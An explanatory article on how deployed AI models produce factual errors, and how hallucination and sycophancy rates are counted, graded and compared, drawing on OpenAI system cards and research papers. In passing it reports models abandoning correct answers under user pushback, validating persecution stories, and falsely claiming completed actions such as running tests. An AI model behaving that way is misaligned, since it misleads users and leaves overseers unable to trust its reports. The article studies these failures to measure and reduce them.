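# How deployed language models get real-world facts wrong, and how their use reveals it

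## What does it mean for a deployed model to be wrong about the world?

A language model is a program that writes text one piece at a time, choosing each piece according to probabilities learned from a very large body of writing. An assistant is a product, such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, that combines a language model with the instructions, web search, memory and other tools a company has added. ChatGPT alone has more than 800 million weekly users, according to *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), and some of the answers those users get are false.

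Researchers use *hallucination* to mean a plausible false statement that a model presents as fact. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) notes that this failure differs fundamentally from the human perceptual experience. The term also fits poorly when an assistant agrees with a mistaken user, reinforces a delusion over a long conversation or reports work it never did.

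### How developers make an assistant

A language model first learns the patterns of language from a large collection of text, a stage called pretraining. The resulting base model can continue almost any passage fluently. All its information about the world comes from that text, so it has a *knowledge cutoff*, a date after which the training data contains little or nothing.

Developers turn a base model into an assistant by training it further. OpenAI described how it does this in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), which it published after withdrawing a faulty update to its model GPT-4o. It first trains the base model on ideal replies written by people or existing models. It then uses reinforcement learning, in which the model writes replies to a prompt, reward signals rate them, and training makes the higher-rated replies more likely. The ratings often come from a *reward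 model*, a second model trained on people's preferences to predict which reply they would favour. Developers now also use synthetic data generated from written principles, but according to Sharma and colleagues, human feedback is still central and can reward agreement over accuracy.

A deployed product keeps changing after release. OpenAI shipped five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year. OpenAI can also rewrite the *system prompt*, a block of instructions that the developer places before every conversation. When the April 2025 update turned out to flatter users, OpenAI changed the system prompt late on a Sunday night, then spent about 24 hours restoring the older model. Search gives the model web pages to read, and memory carries details from earlier chats into new ones.

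One product name can cover several models. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the document that reports the model's test results and risks at release, describes a router that sends some questions to a fast model and others to a slower one that reasons at length. Once a user reaches a usage limit, smaller versions take over. Two people who ask ChatGPT the same question on the same afternoon may therefore get answers from different models that were given different material. A wrong answer can come from the model, the router's choice of model, or the material the model was given.

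### Five kinds of failure

The examples in this table are invented. The last column gives the evidence that someone would need in order to catch the failure.

| Failure | Example | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| False statement from memory | Without searching, the assistant dates a town's bridge to 1931; it opened in 1947. | A reliable source on the bridge |
| False or outdated statement despite search | The assistant finds a three-year-old page and names a transit director who has since left. | The page it found, and a current source |
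| Giving way to a mistaken user | The assistant correctly gives Canberra as Australia's capital, then accepts Sydney when the user objects. | The answer before the objection |
| Strengthening a false belief over many turns | Over sixty messages, a user's hunch that a colleague is poisoning him goes from "unlikely" to "well supported". | The whole conversation |
| False action report | The assistant writes that all 14 software tests passed, having run none. | A log of what it actually ran |

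Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3, an openly available Chinese model, for a co-author's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts, it gave three different wrong dates. A reply of "I don't know" would have been an *abstention*, which leaves the user no better informed but doesn't give them a false belief.

Search changes how a model gets facts wrong but doesn't eliminate errors, since the page may be wrong or old, or the model may misread a good one. A *flip* is a change of answer after a user objects. Many flips are welcome because the user may be right, but a flip is harmful when it replaces a right answer with a wrong one.

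Failures in long conversations are harder to locate because the decisive error may not be in any single message. Sharma and colleagues studied conversations with Claude, Anthropic's assistant, and found that in some of them Claude validated elaborate stories of persecution with words such as "CONFIRMED". OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) lists several kinds of false action reports, in which a model wrongly claims that it completed an action, has access to a tool, verified something or still has work running in the background.

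### Errors against a text, errors against the world, and lies

An assistant often works from supplied material, such as a contract, a news article or a page of search results, and its reply can then go wrong in two separate ways. *HAD* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes *faithfulness*, which is whether a reply is consistent with itself and with the instructions and text the assistant received, from *factuality*, which is whether the reply is consistent with the world. A summary can be faithful but false if it accurately repeats an article's wrong death toll, or unfaithful but true if it adds a correct detail that the article doesn't contain.

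Checking a model's answers only against an encyclopedia would miss much of what it gets wrong about documents it is given. *Not Wrong, But Untrue* (2025) tested ChatGPT, Gemini and NotebookLM, Google's tool for working with a user's own files, with the kind of questions reporters ask about documents. Twelve of the 40 replies contained some kind of hallucination, including fabricated quotations and a claim about lawmakers and Chinese policy that did not appear in the cited document. Forty replies are too few to rank the tools with confidence, but enough to show the type of error.

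Kalai and colleagues make a similar distinction in different terms. An *intrinsic* hallucination contradicts the user's prompt, as when DeepSeek-V3 counted two or three Ds in "DEEPSEEK", while an *extrinsic* one contradicts the training data or external reality. The training data and reality can differ while a product is in daily use. After an office-holder resigns, for example, a reply can match the training data and still be false.

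A false statement is a lie only if the speaker believes it to be untrue, and a wrong birthday is not evidence that the model held the right one. OpenAI's GPT-5 card uses the word "deception" only for replies that misrepresent the model's internal reasoning or the actions it took. A checker can test for this by comparing the reply with the log of tool calls or with the *chain of thought*, the working text that a reasoning model writes before it answers. Establishing that a model falsely reported its actions therefore requires no theory of what it wanted. The card attributes some deception to training in which a fallible grader gives confident bluffs a high reward.

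### The dispute over sycophancy

*Sycophancy* is agreeing with, or flattering, a user at the expense of accuracy or sound judgement. Specialists disagree on a more precise definition. *What Counts as AI Sycophancy?* (Ye, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 70 papers and sorted the behaviours by whether the model defers to the user's *position* (a claim or opinion) or to the user as a *person* (abilities or feelings), and by whether it does so openly or implicitly, through tone, framing and omission. Most of the papers, 44, examined open deference to a mistaken, checkable claim. Only one examined implicit deference to a user's supposed abilities.

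The same team then asked 106 experts to rate 24 behaviours from −3, highly non-sycophantic, to +3, highly sycophantic. Of these experts, 94.3% agreed that sycophancy is a significant problem in current systems. They agreed much less on which behaviours qualify. The reliability of a single expert's ratings was only 0.18, on a scale where 1 would mean that any expert could stand in for any other. Averaging all 106 experts' ratings still gave a very stable ordering, so the field does share a general view of which behaviours are more sycophantic. Changing from a correct to an incorrect answer after a user pushes back ranked highest. The experts disagreed mostly about softer behaviour towards the user. Open flattery and validation averaged 1.15, while deferential tone and withheld criticism averaged 0.14, close to neutral.

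Definitions of sycophancy differ. *Pander Score* (2026) covers only factual claims and counts a model as pandering when its support for a claim varies with the user's apparent stance in ways that new evidence from the user doesn't account for. *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy* (2026) defines it as a failure to maintain the boundary between getting along with the user and keeping to what is true. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) defines it as actively affirming the user's views and reasoning, whether or not the user is right. SB 1119, a California bill, defines it by its consequences, such as impairment of the user's autonomy, without specifying which behaviours produce them.

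The definition of sycophancy matters because tests of different behaviours can give conflicting results. Ye and colleagues point to two standard tests that ranked the same models in opposite order. SycEval, which measures whether models give in to factual rebuttals, ranked Gemini as the most sycophantic, while ELEPHANT, which measures validation and framing in personal advice, ranked it as the least. Measuring only how often models change their answers doesn't solve the problem either. In *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, Huang and Zhang (2026) object that a single such rate counts corrections and capitulations alike. A company that announces a fall in sycophancy therefore needs to say which behaviour fell.

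### Counting failures

Most confusion about assistants' accuracy comes from stating a failure rate without its denominator, which is commonly the number of claims, replies, conversations or users.

An assistant's error rate depends on whether we count claims or replies. If a reply makes ten factual claims and each independently has a 5% chance of being false, the chance that the reply contains at least one falsehood is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. Real errors tend to cluster, which lowers the 40% figure, but longer replies still have more chances to go wrong. A chart in the GPT-5 card, *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)*, shows that the choice of unit can reverse a ranking. OpenAI's older reasoning model o3 had a slightly smaller share of incorrect claims than GPT-4o (12.7% against 12.9%), but a larger share of replies with at least one major error (22.0% against 20.6%).

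Besides using different units, those two measures count errors of different severity, since the claim figure includes minor errors and the reply figure does not. Changing how severe an error must be to count can change how models rank. In *How Much Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?* (2026), a study of systems that answer legal questions from retrieved documents, GPT-4 often had slightly fewer hallucinations overall, but GPT-5 consistently had fewer under a stricter definition aimed at claims that directly contradict the evidence.

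An error rate also depends on whether abstentions count in the denominator. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* compares two small models on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. The older o4-mini answered 24% correctly and 75% wrongly, and abstained on 1%. Its successor, gpt-5-thinking-mini, answered 22% correctly and 26% wrongly, and abstained on 52%. The older model is slightly more accurate, but its error rate over all questions is nearly three times as high. The gap narrows to about 76% against 54% when only attempted questions are counted. All of these figures are correct, but a reader who sees only one of them will misjudge the models.

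When beliefs build up over many messages, the natural unit to assess is the whole conversation. Sharma and colleagues rated 1.5 million Claude conversations and found severe potential for distorting a user's sense of reality in fewer than one in a thousand. This rate measures potential rather than actual distortion, because a transcript seldom shows what the user went on to believe. Even a low rate can amount to many conversations. At a hypothetical hundred million conversations a day, one in two thousand would be fifty thousand a day.

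The share of users who encounter an error can far exceed the share of messages that contain one, because a single error is enough to count a person who sent hundreds of messages. The share of users also depends on whether they are counted over a week or a year. *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) shows a similar gap, although it measures signs of mental illness in users rather than errors by the model. OpenAI estimated that possible signs of psychosis or mania appeared in 0.01% of messages and in 0.07% of users active in a given week.

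### Traffic, test sets and graders

Every rate also depends on where the conversations came from and who judged them. Studies rarely cover all *production traffic*, the real conversations that users have with a released model. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) analysed about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from users who let OpenAI use their data to improve models. It excluded temporary chats, business accounts, traffic from other companies' software and any conversation with an attached file, such as one where a lawyer uploads a contract.

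A *test set* is a fixed collection of prompts that a developer runs through a model, usually before release. Developers often deliberately choose hard prompts. One important kind, the *user-flagged set*, is built from conversations in which users reported a factual error. OpenAI uses one in its GPT-6 Astra card and warns that it expects error rates on the set to be far higher than in ordinary use. Developers can use such a set to check whether a new model makes fewer mistakes than the old one on the same difficult material, but not to estimate how often users will encounter mistakes.

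A *grader* labels replies as correct, false or otherwise faulty. It can be a person, but at this scale it is nearly always another model. For GPT-5, OpenAI used a model with web access to pick out claims and check them, and people who assessed the same claims agreed with it 75% of the time. People may not agree with each other any more often than that. In *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?* (2026), two graduate students labelled the same 200 claims and agreed on 73%, while a small OpenAI model agreed with each of them on about 77%. A model and a person can also agree and both be wrong, because they can share a misconception.

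Rare failures are the hardest for a grader to count accurately. Suppose one conversation in 10,000 contains a serious fault, and a grader labels 99% of faulty and 99% of sound conversations correctly. Among a million conversations, it would flag 99 of the 100 faulty ones along with 9,999 sound ones, so the raw count would be about 100 times too high. Williams and colleagues therefore treat their rates as the output of a fixed measuring procedure, validated but possibly imperfect, and run the same procedure before and after release. If the grader's bias is steady, it distorts that comparison less than it distorts any single figure taken as the true rate.

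## How often are widely used assistants wrong in ordinary use?

When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, it published error rates for prompts representative of real ChatGPT conversations, with web browsing on. The slower reasoning model, gpt-5-thinking, got 4.5% of its factual claims wrong, and 4.8% of its replies contained at least one major false claim. For its predecessor, o3, the figures were 12.7% and 22.0%. Most questions went to the faster gpt-5-main, so its error rates were more typical of ChatGPT. They were more than twice those of gpt-5-thinking, at 9.6% of claims and 11.6% of replies.

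OpenAI has released many newer models since then. The August chart is still useful because it also shows the number of correct claims per reply, so readers can work out how the two error rates are related.

### How the grader finds errors

OpenAI's grader, a model with web access, produced these figures. OpenAI describes this kind of grading for two public tests, LongFact and FActScore. LongFact asks for detailed answers about people, places or concepts, and FActScore asks for biographies. The model o3 first lists every factual claim in the reply that is relevant to the prompt. OpenAI then splits the claims into batches of ten and gives another copy of o3 each batch with the prompt and the full reply. That copy searches the web and marks each claim true, false or unsure.

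The measured error rate depends on how the grader splits a reply into claims. If only the year is wrong in "The museum opened in Leeds in 1974", the sentence's error rate is 100% if the grader counts it as one claim and 50% if the grader counts the place and the year separately.

People disagreed with the grader on a quarter of the claims they checked. OpenAI inspected those disagreements and found that the grader tended to catch real errors that people had missed. This suggests the sample contained far more errors than gpt-5-thinking's ordinary output. If the grader had called only 4.5% of the sampled claims false, a 25% disagreement rate would mean that people had found many more errors than the grader did, the opposite of what OpenAI reports. The grader's 75% agreement with people is therefore weak evidence of how well it performs when nearly every claim is true.

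The advantage of gpt-5-thinking over o3 was also larger on the public tests than in ChatGPT. It made less than a fifth as many factual errors as o3 on those tests, while its rate of false claims on prompts representative of ChatGPT traffic was about a third of o3's.

### From false claims to faulty replies

Replies from gpt-5-thinking contained 7.2 correct claims on average. If 95.5% of claims were correct, replies averaged about 7.5 claims in total (7.2 ÷ 0.955). If each claim also had an independent 4.5% chance of being false, about 29% of replies would contain at least one false claim (1 − 0.955^7.5).

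The 29% covers replies with any false claim, including a date that is off by a year. OpenAI's figure of 4.8%, a sixth as large, covers only replies with a major error. For o3, the same calculation gives about 70% of replies with some error, compared with a reported 22.0% with a major one.

Because errors cluster, 29% is only a rough estimate, but we can set limits on the share of gpt-5-thinking's replies with any factual error without assuming that errors are independent. At 7.5 claims per reply, with 4.5% of claims false, the average reply had 0.34 false claims, so at most 34% of replies contained one. At least 4.8% did, since that many contained a major one. The published figures don't narrow this range further.

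### Why GPT-5's error rate later fell to 1.1%

OpenAI repeated the exercise for GPT-5.2 in December 2025. The December values below come from Marina Lyubimova's summary of the charts in OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025).

| Model | Published | False claims | Replies with a major error |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | August 2025 | 12.9% | 20.6% |
| o3 | August 2025 | 12.7% | 22.0% |
| gpt-5-main | August 2025 | 9.6% | 11.6% |
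| gpt-5-thinking | August 2025 | 4.5% | 4.8% |
| GPT-5 Thinking | December 2025 | 1.1% | 7.3% |
| GPT-5.1 Thinking | December 2025 | 1.5% | 8.8% |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | December 2025 | 0.8% | 5.8% |

The two rows for GPT-5's reasoning model are hard to reconcile. The share of its claims that were false fell to a quarter of the August figure, but the share of its replies with a major error rose by half. A more accurate model, or an easier set of prompts, should have lowered both.

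OpenAI does not explain the change in the December card. It notes that comparison figures come from the latest versions of older models and "may vary slightly" from those published at launch, but a fourfold drop is larger than that. Its description of the measure also changed, from claims with "minor or major errors" in August to claims with "a factual error" in December.

If replies still contained about 7.5 claims, an error rate of 1.1% would mean 0.083 false claims per reply. But 7.3% of replies had a major error, so nearly nine in ten false claims would have had to be major, each in a different reply. That is plausible if the grader had largely stopped counting minor errors. Alternatively, the replies may have grown longer, or the grader may have started splitting them into more claims. At about 31 claims per reply, a 1.1% error rate would mean 0.34 false claims per reply, the same as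 in August, and users would have seen no improvement.

So the fall from 4.5% to 1.1% is poor evidence that GPT-5 became four times as accurate. The December rows are safer to compare with each other, since OpenAI published them together for that purpose. In those rows, GPT-5.1 Thinking did worse than GPT-5 Thinking on both measures, and GPT-5.2 Thinking then did better than either.

### With search and without it

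OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.2* (2025) reported that replies with errors were 30% less common than with GPT-5.1. With search on, 93.9% of GPT-5.2 Thinking's answers had no errors, up from 91.2%. Without search, the share rose only from 87.3% to 88.0%, which means about 6% fewer faulty answers. The system card published the same day described GPT-5.2 Thinking more modestly, as "on par with (or slightly better) than its predecessors".

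The announcement doesn't state how serious an error had to be to count. Its figures imply errors in 8.8% of GPT-5.1's answers with search, the same share Lyubimova gives for replies with a major error, so the announcement's count probably leaves out minor errors.

By this measure, roughly one in 16 answers from OpenAI's best widely available reasoning model at the end of 2025 contained an error when the model could use search, and one in eight when it couldn't. Ordinary users may have seen more errors, because OpenAI ran the models at maximum reasoning effort, which many users never choose. OpenAI also ran them in a research environment, which can give slightly different output from ChatGPT.

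*GPT‑5.2* (stephenvantran, 2025) cites a Mashable report that gave hallucination rates of 10.9% for GPT-5.2 Thinking, 12.7% for GPT-5.1 Thinking and 16.8% for GPT-5 Thinking. The 12.7% matches OpenAI's figure for GPT-5.1 answers without search, so these rates are most likely the share of replies that contained a hallucination with browsing off. A reader could therefore have seen the hallucination rate of GPT-5.2 Thinking given as 0.8%, 5.8% or 10.9%.

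OpenAI also reported an error rate below 1% for GPT-5.2 Thinking, with browsing, in each of five areas: business and marketing research, finance and tax, law and regulation, academic essays, and current events. Given how many replies contained errors overall, this is almost certainly a share of claims, not of replies. Even at that rate, errors add up in long documents. A legal memo with 50 claims, each with an independent 0.9% chance of being false, would contain at least one false claim more than a third of the time.

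### Test sets built from past failures

For its 2026 models, OpenAI has put much more weight on prompts chosen for their difficulty. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026) describes three sets: one of ChatGPT prompts that call for many facts, one flagged by users, and one of difficult medical, legal and financial questions. OpenAI warns that the results do not reflect error rates in production. It also changed the reply-level measure to count replies with any factual error instead of only those with a major one, so these results can't extend the 2025 series.

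User-flagged sets can't give an everyday error rate because they leave out nearly all the conversations that went well. If a developer reruns an assistant on the conversations its users reported, it might fail 60% of the time, since these are questions it got wrong before. That could happen whether its everyday error rate was 5% or 0.5%. Users also miss errors that sound right to them, so the set contains few of the mistakes that are hardest to notice.

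OpenAI compared two models on a user-flagged set when it launched GPT-5.4, and again in its *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026). The Decoder's *ChatGPT update rolls out GPT-5.5 Instant with fewer hallucinations* gives OpenAI's results for GPT-5.5 Instant, the faster model. DataNorth's *OpenAI updates GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Luna* gives OpenAI's results for the replacements for GPT-5.5 Instant that OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026) introduced in August. A dash means the source gives no figure.

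| New model | Compared with | Prompts | Fewer false claims | Fewer replies with any error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.2 | User-flagged | 33% | 18% |
| GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.4 | User-flagged | 23% | 3% |
| GPT-5.5 Instant | GPT-5.3 Instant | User-flagged | 37.3% | – |
| GPT-5.5 Instant | GPT-5.3 Instant | Medicine, law, finance | 52.5% | – |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | GPT-5.5 Instant | Medicine, law, finance | – | about 62% |
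| GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-5.5 Instant | Medicine, law, finance | – | about 68% |

The GPT-5.5 row needs interpretation because OpenAI wrote that the model's claims were "23% more likely to be factually correct". This presumably means 23% fewer false claims, since a literal 23% increase would be impossible if more than about 81% of GPT-5.4's claims were already correct.

The improvement in replies is much smaller because, according to OpenAI, GPT-5.5 makes more claims per reply. In the earlier example, a model makes ten claims per reply, 5% of them false, and about 40% of its replies contain a mistake. If a newer model gets 3.85% of its claims wrong, its error rate per claim is 23% lower, but at 12 or 13 claims per reply, about 39% of its replies still contain a mistake. The newer model helps someone who needs a single date, but someone who pastes the whole answer into a report will pass on a mistake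 almost as often as before.

Even relative improvements on flagged conversations may be somewhat inflated, because these conversations overrepresent the weak points of the models whose users did the flagging. A new model with the same overall accuracy but different weak points would do better on them.

On representative ChatGPT prompts, however, OpenAI estimated in the GPT-5.5 card that GPT-5.5 fabricated facts more often than GPT-5.4 Thinking. OpenAI suspects that removing personal details from the conversations led the grader to raise false alarms, perhaps more for one model than for the other, and said it would investigate.

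For GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, OpenAI reported two measures on the user-flagged set. The first, the response-level hallucination rate, is the share of replies with any factual error. The second is how often the model repeats the error the user flagged. If a user had reported a wrong deadline for a visa application, and Astra now gives the right deadline but the wrong fee, the reply counts as an error on the first measure but not on the second. A developer that tracked only repeated errors would therefore miss the wrong fee.

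OpenAI found that Astra made substantially fewer factual errors than GPT-5.6 Sol and was significantly less likely to repeat flagged errors. The gains were largest at settings with very little reasoning, which matters for people who want quick replies.

### Real conversations that people checked

All these figures come from a company testing its own products, usually with another model as the judge. Ren, Gruhlke and Lauscher (2025) used human annotators in *Detecting Hallucinations in Authentic LLM-Human Interactions*. Their dataset, AuthenHallu, contains 400 conversations, each with two questions and two replies, from a public set of a million chats recorded between April and August 2023. The annotators found hallucinations in 251 of the 800 replies (31.4%), and in 60% of the replies to questions about mathematics and numbers.

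The 31.4% covers more than false statements about the world. Of the faulty replies, 85 conflicted with the user's request, and nine were inconsistent with themselves or the earlier conversation. One reply counted as a hallucination gave a general description of amphetamine to a user who had asked how to make it. Only 157 replies, or 19.6% of all replies, conflicted with facts, and that figure is the closest to what OpenAI measures.

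Even for 2023, this rate covers only some kinds of use. Ren and colleagues kept only English conversations with exactly two exchanges, removed very short and very long questions, and dropped groups of conversations about stories and code. From what remained, they chose the conversations closest to the centre of each topic group, which gives a good spread of typical questions but leaves out unusual ones.

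Labelling the conversations took considerable judgement. Three annotators independently labelled the first 200, with an agreement score of 0.591, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. A single annotator labelled the other 200. Ren and colleagues also tried language models as detectors, without search or other aids, and found them too unreliable for real conversations. OpenAI's grader, unlike these detectors, has web access.

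AuthenHallu also provides direct evidence that errors cluster. If errors in the two replies of a conversation were independent, about 53% of conversations would contain at least one faulty reply. Only 40.8% did, because 88 conversations had two faulty replies, more than twice as many as expected by chance. The 29% calculated earlier for gpt-5-thinking is probably too high for the same reason, although errors may cluster more or less strongly within a single reply than between replies.

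### Answering from memory

Error rates are far higher on tests that ask hard questions and don't allow search. On SimpleQA, the set of short factual questions described earlier, gpt-5-thinking got 40% of questions wrong without web access, compared with 4.5% of its claims on ChatGPT prompts with browsing. Both the questions and the tools differ, so the gap doesn't measure the effect of search alone.

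OpenAI's traffic figures compare its own models with one another. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), a test from the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis, compares models from different companies on the same questions. Its 6,000 questions come from academic and industry sources and cover 42 topics in areas such as law, health and software engineering. A model gains points for a right answer, loses points for a wrong one and loses nothing for declining to answer. Scores run from −100 to 100, and a model that gives as many wrong answers as right ones scores zero.

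Only four of 40 models scored above zero when the test appeared in November 2025, and the best score was 13, according to The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*. Claude Fable 5.2 now leads with 67 in the latest results, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026). The test was revised in between, so the two scores aren't strictly comparable, but the revision removed questions that had become too easy and lowered most models' scores, so it can't explain the rise. There is also no sign that models have memorised the published questions. Across 86 models, scores on the public and private questions differed by 0.2 points on average.

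The test's "hallucination rate" is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of all responses that were not correct, including partial answers and refusals. In April 2026, Artificial Analysis listed GPT-5.5 as the most accurate model, with 57% of questions right and a hallucination rate of 86%. That rate does not mean that 86% of its answers were wrong, as karozieminski explains. The model failed to answer 43% of the questions correctly, and it gave wrong answers to 86% of those, or about 37% of all questions.

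The same calculation shows that the current leaders behave very differently. Claude Fable 5.2 answers 79% of questions correctly, and its score of 67 implies that it gets about 12% wrong, so its hallucination rate is a little under 60%. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Argon have the lowest hallucination rates, at 4%, so they answer at most 4% of all questions wrongly, whatever their accuracy. LFM3-1.7B, a tiny model with 1.7 billion parameters, has the next-lowest rate, at 8%. A model that knows very little can still have a low hallucination rate if it declines to answer nearly everything it doesn't know.

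## Why does a model state a falsehood when it could say it does not know?

To decline a question it can't answer, a model has to detect that it lacks the answer, and having more knowledge can make that harder. Kalai and colleagues note that a small model with no Māori can answer "I don't know", while one with some Māori has to estimate how likely each of its answers is to be right. Large models often get this estimate wrong. In November 2025 the same team asked three assistants what "PGGB" stands for, and all three gave a wrong answer instead of "I don't know". ChatGPT answered "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth", Claude named an investment fund and DeepSeek answered "Perfect Guard Group Buy".

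The example comes from *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), published in *Nature*. The paper presents a theory that its four authors, three of them then at OpenAI, first published in September 2025. According to the theory, pretraining produces a model that makes up facts it had no way to learn, and the tests developers use to compare models then reward it for guessing.

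### Why pretraining produces errors

Kalai and colleagues first consider judging whether a text is valid or contains an error, which is easier than writing valid text. Any language model can be used to judge, because it assigns a probability to every text, and we can label a text valid if its probability is high enough and invalid otherwise. If true statements look just like false ones, as with strangers' birthdays, the model will judge them badly, and the team proved that it must then also write errors.

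The proof uses an imaginary exam for the judge. Half the exam's texts come from the training data, which we assume contains no errors, and half are picked at random from all the plausible errors. The model labels a text valid if it gives the text a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of plausible errors. Then

err ≥ 2 × err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

- **err** is the probability that a text the model generates is an error.
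- **err_iiv** is the share of exam texts that the model mislabels ("iiv" stands for "is it valid").
- **|V|** is the number of plausible valid texts.
- **δ** measures miscalibration. Take all the texts that the model labels valid. δ is the gap between the total probability the model gives them and the share of the training distribution they make up.

The judge can make two kinds of mistake, and each implies that the model generates errors. If the judge accepts a false text, the model must generate that text with a probability above 1/|E|, more than twice the text's weight in the exam. If the judge rejects true texts, the model gives each of them a low probability, at most 1/|E|, even though together they make up a non-negligible share of the training distribution. A well-calibrated model gives low-probability texts about the same total probability as the training distribution does. The valid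 ones can account for at most |V|/|E| of that total probability, so the rest must go to errors.

Suppose a person's birthday appears nowhere in the training data. One date is right and 364 are wrong, and the model gives each date a probability of 1/365. That is below the threshold of 1/364, so the model labels every date invalid. It gets only the true half of the exam wrong, so err_iiv is 1/2. No date passes the threshold, so δ is zero. The formula gives an error rate of at least 1 − 1/364, and the model's actual error rate is 364/365. Both are about 99.7%.

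Adding "I don't know" to the training data doesn't solve the problem, because a base model learns to imitate the text, including how often "I don't know" appears in it. A program that answered from a fixed list and otherwise abstained would make no errors, but it would be badly calibrated. Pretraining tends to push this miscalibration, δ, towards zero, because a model that gives its high-probability texts too much or too little total weight can improve its predictions by correcting the imbalance. The argument that errors are unavoidable therefore applies only to base models. Later training can move a model away from calibration, and Kalai and colleagues reproduce an OpenAI chart in which GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions before reinforcement learning and less so afterwards.

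### Facts that appear only once

For arbitrary facts, the theory gives a way to estimate the error rate from the training data. For example, the training data might contain ten sentences about birthdays: five about Einstein, three about Marie Curie, and one each about two people with obituaries in a local paper. Two of the ten sentences state a fact that appears only once, so the *singleton rate* is 20%. By a method Alan Turing devised, this is also the estimated chance that the next such sentence will be about someone new. A base model asked about that person can only guess and will almost always be wrong, so its expected error rate is about 20%, even if it remembers both obituaries perfectly.

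The full theorem applies to facts that follow no pattern, and it holds with at least 99% probability:

err ≥ sr − 2/m − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

Here sr is the singleton rate, m is the smallest number of wrong answers available for any question, and N is the number of training examples. With only ten training sentences, the third term is so large that the formula gives no minimum error rate above zero. With 100 million examples, a singleton rate of 20% and 364 wrong dates per person, a perfectly calibrated model must be wrong at least 18% of the time. Kalai and colleagues also proved that a calibrated model can get close to this minimum, so the singleton rate is close to the lowest error rate such a model can achieve.

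The theorem fits some of what models do. Country capitals appear many times in the training data, and models rarely get them wrong. According to Kalai and colleagues, experiments by Miao and Kearns largely confirm the link between singletons, calibration and hallucination. But models are also known for inventing books and articles, even though most real publications are mentioned repeatedly online and so should have a low singleton rate. Kalai and colleagues suggest that a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database does. That may be right, but then the singleton theorem doesn't explain one of the best-known kinds of hallucination.

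### Why later training doesn't remove guessing

Developers could use later training to teach a model to abstain when it is unsure. Most tests discourage this because they give one point for a right answer and nothing for anything else. A guess with a 30% chance of being right earns 0.3 points on average, while abstaining earns none. Even guessing a birthday at random, with a 1-in-365 chance of being right, scores higher on average than answering "I don't know".

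When errors are penalized, abstaining can score better than guessing. Suppose a right answer scores 1, an abstention scores 0 and an error loses t/(1 − t) points. If a model answers with probability c of being right, its expected score is c − (1 − c) × t/(1 − t), which is above zero only when c is greater than t. For answering to be worthwhile only above 75% confidence, t must be 0.75, so an error loses 0.75/0.25, or 3 points. The team's 2025 preprint mistakenly gives this penalty as 2, and the *Nature* version corrects it.

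| Chance of being right | Expected score if errors cost 0 | If errors cost 1 | If errors cost 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.30 | −0.40 | −1.80 |
| 70% | 0.70 | 0.40 | −0.20 |
| 80% | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.20 |

Kalai and colleagues examined ten influential tests and found that nine gave no credit for admitting uncertainty. The exception, WildBench, uses a model to grade replies to real users from 1 to 10. Under its instructions, "I don't know" would probably score a 3 or 4 for being unhelpful, but a fair reply that contains hallucinations could score a 5 or 6.

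The team accepts that tests don't directly cause hallucinations, but argues that developers use test scores to choose data, designs and training methods, so a method that makes a model more cautious appears to make it worse. The same problem arises during training if the reward treats "I don't know" as a wrong answer.

### What changes when errors cost points

The earlier SimpleQA comparison between o4-mini and gpt-5-thinking-mini shows how much the scoring rule matters. Per 100 questions, o4-mini got 75 wrong and gpt-5-thinking-mini got 26 wrong. Without a penalty for wrong answers, each model's score is its number of right answers.

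| Model | Errors cost 0 | Errors cost 1 | Errors cost 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 24 | −51 | −201 |
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 22 | −4 | −56 |

The older model scores higher only if the penalty for an error is close to zero, and a penalty of 0.05 points would put the newer one ahead. But both score below zero when an error loses a full point, so a model that refused every question would score higher than either. Even gpt-5-thinking-mini was wrong more often than right when it answered.

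For the *Nature* paper, the team reran SimpleQA on o4-mini and GPT-5-mini, first in the usual way and then with an instruction to guess when unsure. In the usual test, GPT-5-mini got 16.0% right and 20.8% wrong, while o4-mini got 20.6% right and 76.8% wrong. When both were told to guess, GPT-5-mini answered nearly every question and scored slightly higher than o4-mini, 21.8% right against 20.2%, so o4-mini's lead in the usual test had come from guessing more often.

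This rerun also shows that the questions GPT-5-mini had declined were mostly ones it would have answered incorrectly. Telling it to guess added 5.8 percentage points of right answers and 55.9 of wrong ones. If the answers it was already giving stayed the same, only about 9% of the extra answers were right, compared with 43% of those it gave without the instruction.

### Testing the theory by changing the reward

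The most direct evidence that incentives matter comes from *TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025), which trained two small open models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B. Each model wrote several replies to each question, and training made the replies that scored above the group's average more likely. One version of the reward gave +1 for a right answer and −1 for anything else. Wrong answers and abstentions scored the same, so the model learned nothing about which was better. The other version gave 0 for an abstention.

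The table gives Llama's average results on four sets of factual questions, without any retrieved documents.

| Llama 3.1 8B | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 32.1% | 53.1% |
| Abstention scores −1, like an error | 36.7% | 63.3% |
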